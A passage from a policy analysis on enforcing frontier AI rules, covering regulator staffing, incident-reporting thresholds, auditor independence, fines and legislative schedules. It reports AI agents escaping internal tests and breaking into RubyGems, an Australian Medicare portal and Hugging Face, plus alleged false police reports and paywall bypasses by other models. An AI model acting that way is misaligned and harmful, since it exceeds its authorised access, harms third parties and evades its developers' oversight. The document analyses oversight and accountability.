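| California attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Eight lawyers on the OpenAI case, besides the attorney general (November 2026) | State budget | Mainly legal | Through subpoenas and courts | Fines, court orders | 3 months, to January 2026 |
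| New York's financial regulator and attorney general | New office | Charges on large developers | Untested | Through company disclosures | Fines | 12 months, to January 2027 |
| Illinois attorney general | Existing office | State budget | Mainly legal | Through auditors, from 2028 | Fines | 5 months, to January 2027 |

The British and American testing institutes have the expertise but cannot compel a developer to do anything. The state attorneys general can take a company to court but have few people who can test a model. BIS is the largest of these bodies, but its staff also control exports of many other goods, from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia, a region that includes several alleged smuggling routes for AI chips.

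The EU AI Office is the only one of these bodies with both testers and the power to demand a model, but its small staff is a weakness. According to Soares, 34 of its 145 staff work on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, and the Commission has proposed 38 more people, subject to the 2027 EU budget. If all the new staff joined these two teams, they would have 110 people in total. The research group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, as Lawfare reports in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

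Funding alone won't fill these jobs, because the ordinary US civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000 and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times as much. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should implement SB 53, provides a small example. Since working on it, one contributor has joined the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

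### How the incidents of summer 2026 came to light

On May 11, 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of code that programmers build into their own software. The RubyGems security team announced the attack the next day and paused new registrations. Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, traced it to agents inside OpenAI. The agents had tried to steal users' access keys, but the researchers do not know whether they succeeded.

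Kitts and his colleagues had only the uploaded packages to work from. Many contained the letters "oai" in a name or address. The agents had also been collecting the same sort of public documents as another group, which had misused abandoned wikis and whose agents OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Willison (2026), in a post on the RubyGems report, finds this overlap the most convincing evidence. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the tasks were benign. That may well be true, since the agents seem to have been gathering public information from British government websites, but it does not excuse how they did it.

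The Australian case also began with an ordinary research task. On June 18, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines during internal work at the company. It broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal and opened both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public in late September and criticised OpenAI's response. *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (TechSpot, 2026) puts the delay before disclosure at three months.

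In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* reports OpenAI as saying it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Sources quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* say OpenAI did not notice for a week.

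| Incident | Date in 2026 | Who noticed first | When the public learned of OpenAI's role | Did a law require OpenAI to report it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | May 11 | RubyGems, within a day | September 11, from outside researchers | Probably not |
| Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Apparently OpenAI, at an unknown date | Late September, from the prime minister | Probably not; Australia's data-breach rules apply to the organisation that holds the data |
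| Hugging Face | July | Hugging Face | July | Not in California, according to the state; disputed in the EU |

A private lawsuit alleges that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had such incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) says that one Anthropic model sent a false report to Philadelphia's police and another bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data.

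Willison suggests that OpenAI may still have been unable to find the RubyGems attack in its own logs after the Hugging Face affair, or may have found it and chosen not to tell RubyGems. A reporting law would address only the second possibility, because the deadline usually starts when the developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its agents badly therefore gets more time to report. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by also requiring developers to keep complete logs and search them regularly.

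### What counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 requires developers to report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it causes death or injury. They must also report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Even if no one has been hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

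Nobody was injured in the Hugging Face hack. California said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI safety law, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047, which would have given developers 72 hours to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face attack could have qualified, though lawyers might have disputed whether it "demonstrably" raised that risk. New York's amended law largely follows SB 53's definitions, so it might not cover a similar hack in 2027.

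The EU dispute is over the meaning of "serious incident". The AI Act defines the term by results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. On a narrow reading, a break-in that exposes files but causes no lasting damage is not a serious incident. The code of practice suggests that it can be, because it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. But the code only explains the Act's duties and cannot add to them. A developer could therefore argue that it had nothing to report, even without relying on the Act's exemption for research.

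The broader reading makes more sense for safety. An agent that breaks into a code library could use the same skill against a hospital, and regulators learn more if they hear about the library break-in first. But if developers had to report every failed login by an agent, a small office could miss the serious cases among thousands of trivial ones. A workable rule would require developers to report any unauthorised entry into someone else's system, whether or not it caused harm, and let them group minor attempts in a monthly summary.

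Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. A similar waiver for AI developers should not cover incidents that they hide or keep repeating.

### Auditors and who pays them

An auditor can find a breach that the developer has missed or would rather not report. Auditors are scarce, partly because the work requires knowledge of model training, cybersecurity and sometimes biology. Suppose ten developers each need ten specialists for three months. Spread evenly over a year, the work would take 25 full-time people, but if all ten audits fell due in the same quarter, it would take 100. The accord's December deadline for hiring auditors concentrates demand in this way, and a staggered schedule would need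 far fewer people. California's new systems for certifying evaluators and registering auditors may help buyers tell good firms from bad ones, but they don't train anyone.

An auditor's independence depends on who chooses and pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own environmental auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment there. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but 59% did. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

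AI audits involve more judgment than measuring smoke, so the same reform might work less well. But AI auditors have the same incentive to be lenient, because a developer can replace a strict auditor the next year, and with only a handful of frontier developers, losing one client could ruin a small audit firm. Developers could instead pay into a common fund and have CAISI or a state office choose the auditor.

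Some evaluators, such as METR, avoid the problem by taking no payment from developers for their evaluations. METR depends on donations, but it still needs the companies' cooperation to see internal evidence, as Anthropic's redactions to its October assessment showed. An audit law should therefore give the auditor the right to see the records and to send the regulator an unredacted report.

### Whistleblowers

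Employees can see things that auditors aren't shown. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and update their directors on them every quarter.

The final California AI law protects only whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments reduced the number of people who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer who maintains the servers and notices that test agents are reaching the internet might not qualify. California's general labour law would protect that engineer for reporting something illegal, but a dangerous experiment may be legal.

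In November 2025 the EU AI Office opened a confidential channel for reports about model developers. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. A researcher in San Francisco can use the channel, but may get little help from European employment law if their employer then fires them.

Outside researchers have no access to internal records, but they found the source of the RubyGems attack when official channels had not. They can do this only when a model leaves traces in public, so nobody outside a company could learn from public files that it had skipped a biology test.

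### Complaints and lawsuits so far

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had announced a fine for breaking its frontier AI rules. The table lists the public steps related to SB 53 or the AI Act, and the main actions American officials and campaigners took in response to the escaped agents.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of breaking its own framework | SB 53 |
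| August 3 | Fifteen states write to OpenAI about Hugging Face | A joint demand for information |
| August 24 | Alabama sends OpenAI a subpoena | State investigation |
| August 24 | The EU AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information | AI Act |
| September 30 | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI | State investigation |
| October | The AI Office questions OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents | AI Act |
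| November 12 | Four groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | California's unfair competition law |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance law |

The Midas Project's complaint was the first public test of SB 53. The group said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied breaking the law. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would say only that it was committed to enforcing state law. The attorney general has not announced a case based on the complaint.

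After the Hugging Face incident, officials in several states acted fairly quickly. Iowa's attorney general led the coalition of 15 states (2026), and Alabama's attorney general (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, was about to expand an inquiry into several developers.

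California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI about four months after the attack, under older laws that do not require a critical safety incident. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it had them under control. He seeks penalties and court-ordered changes to the company's practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*). OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial.

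The complaint also shows the limits of the state's power to get evidence. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe every incident in detail. The EU AI Office is better placed to get evidence because it can fine a developer for giving it incomplete or misleading information.

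Elsewhere too, general laws have been quicker to use than AI laws. In January, California used laws that predate SB 53 to order xAI to stop its Grok model from producing sexual images of real people without their consent. The same month, the Commission opened an investigation into X over Grok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

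### Working out whether a fine deters

A fine deters a company that thinks only of money if

p × F > G,

where p is the chance that the enforcer detects and proves the breach, F is the fine and G is what the company gains from the breach. The chance of detection must therefore be greater than G/F.

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and SB 53 allows up to $1 million for each violation. That amount is 0.002% of yearly revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, or about ten and a half minutes of sales. The EU maximum for a general-purpose model is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same developer, that is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days of sales.

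| Gain from the breach | Detection needed with a $1 million fine | Detection needed with a $1.5 billion fine |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Over 10% | Under 0.01% |
| $10 million | No chance is high enough | 0.7% |
| $137 million | No chance is high enough | 9% |
| $1 billion | No chance is high enough | 67% |

New York's fine is large enough to make a company file a routine report that costs $100,000 to prepare, but not to make it delay a profitable model. The higher maximum for later violations, $3 million each, makes little difference.

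The chance of detection is hard to estimate, but it may be low. Outsiders exposed three of OpenAI's known incidents, involving RubyGems, the wikis and Hugging Face. If these are among the 80 or so that the company admitted, the detection rate is about 4%. At that rate, the largest EU fine has an expected cost of $60 million, less than half a day's sales. The true rate for serious incidents could be much higher, because many of the 80 escapes by agents may never have affected anyone outside OpenAI. But regulators rarely impose the maximum fine on a first offender.

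The size of a fine also depends on what counts as one violation. California's unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents, the fine would be at most $200,000, but it could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation.

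Export law offers a better formula. BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction, so the penalty can grow with the gain. A state could similarly take a share of the revenue from a model that a developer released illegally. Raising the chance of detection would also help, probably at lower cost. With an EU-sized fine, each extra percentage point in the chance of detection adds $15 million to the expected penalty, about the yearly cost of 50 evaluators at $300,000 each.

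### Halts, lawsuits and reputation

Taking a product off the market can cost a developer more than any fine in American AI law. Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June. If a company with $50 billion in revenue lost half its sales for that long, it would lose about $1.3 billion, almost as much as the largest EU fine. The real loss would be smaller, since some customers would switch to the company's older models. A sales ban also does nothing about agents that escape from internal tests, so to address those the enforcer would need power over the company's own use of the model.

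Civil lawsuits can cover a company's internal tests. If Bonta proves that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a judge can order the company to make the testing safer. Lawsuits also reveal facts, such as the figure of 80 incidents. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT, filed on June 1, puts Sam Altman at personal risk by naming him as a defendant alongside OpenAI, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

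Other victims will find it harder to sue. Private plaintiffs under California's unfair competition law must show that they lost money or property, which may be difficult for campaign groups. Criminal hacking law generally requires intent, and prosecutors would struggle to prove it when no employee told the agent to break in. For civil cases, a legislature could make developers liable for damage their agents do, regardless of intent. Such a rule would still be of little use against a disaster that cost more than the company could pay.

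Concern for its reputation seems to have had some effect on OpenAI. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to strengthen a law it had opposed. OpenAI may also have hoped to influence a change it expected anyway. Either way, the pressure came from an attack that the public knew about. But RubyGems' users could not hold the May attack against OpenAI until September, when three outside researchers told them that OpenAI's agents had carried it out.

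## Combining the routes to meet a date

None of the routes is both quick and dependable. Export-control orders are fast but legally doubtful, and statutes are slow to pass, though harder to undo. Legislators and scholars have therefore proposed laws that would work faster by drawing on executive orders or company promises, but would be somewhat less precise or accountable.

### Laws that switch on when a capability appears

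A legislature can pass a law before a danger exists and have the duties begin when the danger appears. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany proposes statutes with triggers, which start a duty once models reach a set level, and sliding scales, which make the duty stricter as models improve. For example, he wants legislators to consider now at what point to ban AI systems from physically making the biological agents they design.

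Developers already promise something similar in their safety frameworks. Skladany, a law professor, objects that these promises don't cover every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide what is sufficient. A statute could fix these problems and still let developers know in advance what they will have to do.

A trigger works only if someone can tell when a model has reached it. Anthropic couldn't always tell whether a model had reached its own thresholds, and a regulator would know less. Legislators could make the duty apply unless the developer shows that its model is below the trigger, but the law would then cover some harmless models.

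The trigger must also leave time to prepare. If capability doubles every d months and a safeguard takes L months to start, the trigger should be H ÷ 2^(L/d), where H is the dangerous level. Suppose models become dangerous when they can finish tasks that take a person 160 hours. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a safeguard that takes six months to start needs a trigger set at about 50 hours, and one that takes 18 months needs a trigger set at five hours.

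The best models can already finish tasks of about 40 hours, so a duty triggered at five hours would apply immediately. Capability triggers therefore work better for duties that a company can meet quickly, such as holding back a release, than for duties that require a new agency.

### Broad powers for an agency

Congress can also pass a short law and leave the details to officials. Roll Call reports that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's "kill switch" bill would let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of Homeland Security, decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. Senator Bernie Sanders's much larger plan would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

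Officials can update a rule without another vote in Congress, which helps when a compute threshold goes out of date. But Sanders's department would have to be created before it could write rules, so it would probably take much longer than an existing agency to deliver a safeguard. The Senate draft of September 2026 included a duty of care for AI companies, according to Stan. A duty of care leaves the details to judges, who usually decide only after an injury whether a company took reasonable precautions.

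In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that an approval system for AI models, like those for aircraft and drugs, could survive in court if Congress clearly authorised it. But they worry that ordinary agency procedure may be too slow for AI. Congress exempted BIS from public consultation on export controls and could do the same for an AI regulator. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would instead require the ordinary procedure for every regulation.

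An exemption could save months, but companies and the public would lose the chance to correct a mistake before the rule took effect. Officials could also more easily favour one company. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect from a licensing system that affects speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a judge, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A regulator could meet all four and still work quickly, but not if its standards were secret, like those in the White House framework of August 2026.

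### Emergency powers that start before the rest of a law

The SAFE AI Act and the July FRONTIER bill would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders long before most of their other measures took effect. The office of Rep. Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Such orders would be as quick to issue as an export control, because an existing official could act with a single document.

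Under the July text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, an order would bind the developer as soon as it was delivered. It would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer that disobeyed could pay up to $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for ten years. The Lieu–Moran bill sets fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order and $2 million a day for lacking a working kill switch.

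The July bill is weaker on court review. No court could review a temporary order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The developer would have ten days to ask the department for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, so a Secretary could keep a model offline for five or six weeks, about twice as long as Fable 5 was, and then let the order expire without defending it to a judge. The Secretary would, however, have to send Congress each order within three days and could not repeat a temporary order on the same facts.

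Congress could fix this by letting a judge hear the case within ten days while the order stayed in force. Making sure officials pick the right model would be harder. Without required tests, they depend on what a company, a rival or a whistleblower happens to tell them, so if nobody has noticed a danger, they may use an emergency power too late.

### Using company promises and private testers

A legislature can save time by making companies do what they have already promised. California did this when it required safety frameworks, which most leading developers had already published. This is one reason the first duties could begin three months after the bill was signed. Companies that signed the White House accord have also accepted that its steps might later become law.

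However, companies choose what to promise, and a company that expects its promises to become law has a reason to promise less. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and its allies asked for standards set by "the government, not AI companies". Congress could limit the effect of weak promises by writing into law the strictest practice any developer already follows, instead of the wording that all of them were willing to sign.

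Licensed private verifiers would save the government from hiring a full testing staff. The July FRONTIER bill has the most detailed plan for them. A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would report to the developer and the regulator at the same time, at least every six months, and warn them within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. The regulator would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

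The developer would still choose the verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might attract firms that could not insure themselves against a disaster, but it would remove one of their reasons to be careful. The regulator could try to deter carelessness by threatening to revoke a verifier's licence, but it might hesitate to do so if only two or three verifiers existed.

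Under the July bill, verifiers would mainly judge whether a company's safety framework and practices were adequate. They would not have to approve each model before release. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need a verifier.

### Expiry dates

Expiry dates can make it easier to pass a law quickly, though they don't make a safeguard work sooner. A legislator who doubts a rule may accept it for three years. Roll Call reported that the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act put an expiry date on preemption.

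Dickinson and Frazier favour giving rules expiry dates because a rule's supporters then have to show that it works. They would pair each expiry date with a review that sets out in advance who will judge the rule and by what measures. But companies may postpone expensive changes if they expect a rule to lapse, and the rule may expire just when officials need it.

If a law expires three years after signature but its duties begin 18 months in, officials have 18 months to enforce it, and a review would have to start with perhaps a year of evidence. Legislators can avoid this by counting the three years from the date the duties begin.

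### A schedule for January 1, 2028

Suppose the goal is that by January 1, 2028, an independent body tests every US frontier model before release, backed by the power to order a halt. The president would have had to sign a law with an 18-month delay, such as the SAFE AI Act, by July 1, 2026. If the president signs it on March 1, 2027, testing begins on September 1, 2028, eight months late. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can finish would grow almost fivefold in those eight months.

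The private verifiers in the July FRONTIER bill would arrive even later. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, officials would have until August 28 to write the licensing rules. If they licensed the first verifier on December 1, the largest developers would have until December 1, 2028 to hire one. The first report could arrive as late as June 2029.

The table compares what each measure could provide by the target date.

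| Measure | In place on January 1, 2028 | Missing | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law with an 18-month delay, signed March 1, 2027 | No required testing | Tests, until September 2028 | Congress, which could also postpone the start |
| Emergency power in the same law | Temporary halt orders | Tests that show officials which model to stop | Congress or a court; a Secretary could decline to use it |
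| Illinois audits | A legal duty to have yearly audits | Tests of each model before release; halt power | Illinois legislators, or Congress through preemption |
| Accord auditors | Auditors under contract for a year, if companies keep their word | A duty to test each model, publish results or act on them | Any company, for its own models |
| Export-control order | A halt within hours for models on American developers' servers | Required tests, public standards, a firm legal basis | The administration, a court or Congress |

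None of these measures would meet the goal alone. An emergency power could provide the halt, and the accord's auditors could do some of the testing. The missing part is a legal duty to have every model tested before release. Congress could meet the date by putting that duty into force early and the slower parts of the law later.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | The companies in the accord hire outside auditors |
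| March 1, 2027 | The president signs the law, and the halt power starts |
| June 1, 2027 | Every frontier developer must have an outside evaluator test each new model and must send CAISI the results before release |
| August 28, 2027 | Officials finish rules on minimum tests and evaluators' independence |
| January 1, 2028 | Only evaluators that meet those rules may do the tests |
| September 1, 2028 | Government evaluators begin work inside the companies |

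The testing duty would start after three months, as California's first duties did. Until officials finished their rules, evaluators would test for the dangers listed in each developer's framework, so the early tests would vary in quality. After finishing the rules, officials would have four months to approve evaluators or absorb a delay before the deadline.

The law would have to cover a developer's most capable models even if they fell below the compute threshold. It should also avoid an exemption like the European code's for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator, because that could let a company meet the deadline without having its models tested.

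March 1 is optimistic, because the new Congress begins only in January and the president opposes strict rules. As of September 2026, the FRONTIER Act had not advanced since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Federal testing has some support among Democrats, who will control Congress. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

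If the president signed the law on September 1, 2027, the halt power would still take effect in time, and the testing duty would begin on December 1. But officials would have until February 28, 2028 to finish the rules for evaluators, so on January 1, 2028, outside evaluators would be testing every new model before anyone had checked whether they were competent or independent. If the president signed after October 1, the testing duty would also start too late.

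### The case for waiting

A rushed testing law could require the wrong tests for years. Dickinson and Frazier compare this risk with the US requirement for environmental impact statements, which can cost $250,000 to $2 million each. A government audit found little information on the statements' costs and benefits, yet the requirement remains. An AI law could similarly keep companies paying for an outdated biology test after the main danger was no longer the one it tests for. Legislators might not correct the law, because voters tend to reward visible action more than careful revision.

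Mark and Scher reply that governments usually act after a disaster, which may be too late for an AI system that escapes control. For example, the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But acting early doesn't ensure that officials will choose a rule that works.

Waiting makes the most sense for detailed test methods, which will improve as evaluators gain experience. Much of that experience comes from testing real models, though, so a basic duty to test would produce evidence that legislators could otherwise wait years for. The schedule therefore starts outside tests in June 2027 but gives officials until August to write the first rules. Congress could add a review after two years and let the regulator replace outdated tests without a new vote.

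A quick halt power would also let one official decide which companies may sell their models, and the treatment of Anthropic in June 2026 has already raised suspicions of favouritism. But the government already claims a similar power under export law, with fewer limits. A new statute would reduce the risk of favouritism only if it replaced that power and gave the developer a prompt hearing before a judge. If the export power stayed in place, the administration would have two ways to put pressure on a company.

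### Signs that a route is slipping

Planners can often spot a delay months before a safeguard misses its deadline. The dates in the table follow the schedule for a law signed on March 1, 2027.

| Warning sign | Earlier example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders keep moving a vote | The Senate's AI safety bill, September 2026 | A committee vote by mid-February 2027 |
| Important posts stay empty | EU countries that had not set up authorities for the high-risk rules | A head of the new testing office by May 1 |
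| Standards are missing | The EU's standards for high-risk AI | Draft rules for evaluators by mid-June |
| A company meets a deadline only on paper | xAI's draft framework for the Seoul deadline | A completed audit from each accord company by the end of June |
| A company quietly rewords a limit | Anthropic's security standard, narrowed days before its first use | Changes to each framework before a major release |

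Officials have to publish the draft rules by mid-June because they need about a month for public comments and six weeks for revisions before August 28. If they publish the draft in September, they cannot finish on time without shortening the consultation.

One missed date may mean little, but several in a row are a strong warning. In September 2026, after the Senate talks missed the first date Gold had reported, a planner could have started work on a fallback, such as firmer audit dates under the accord, without waiting for the talks to fail.
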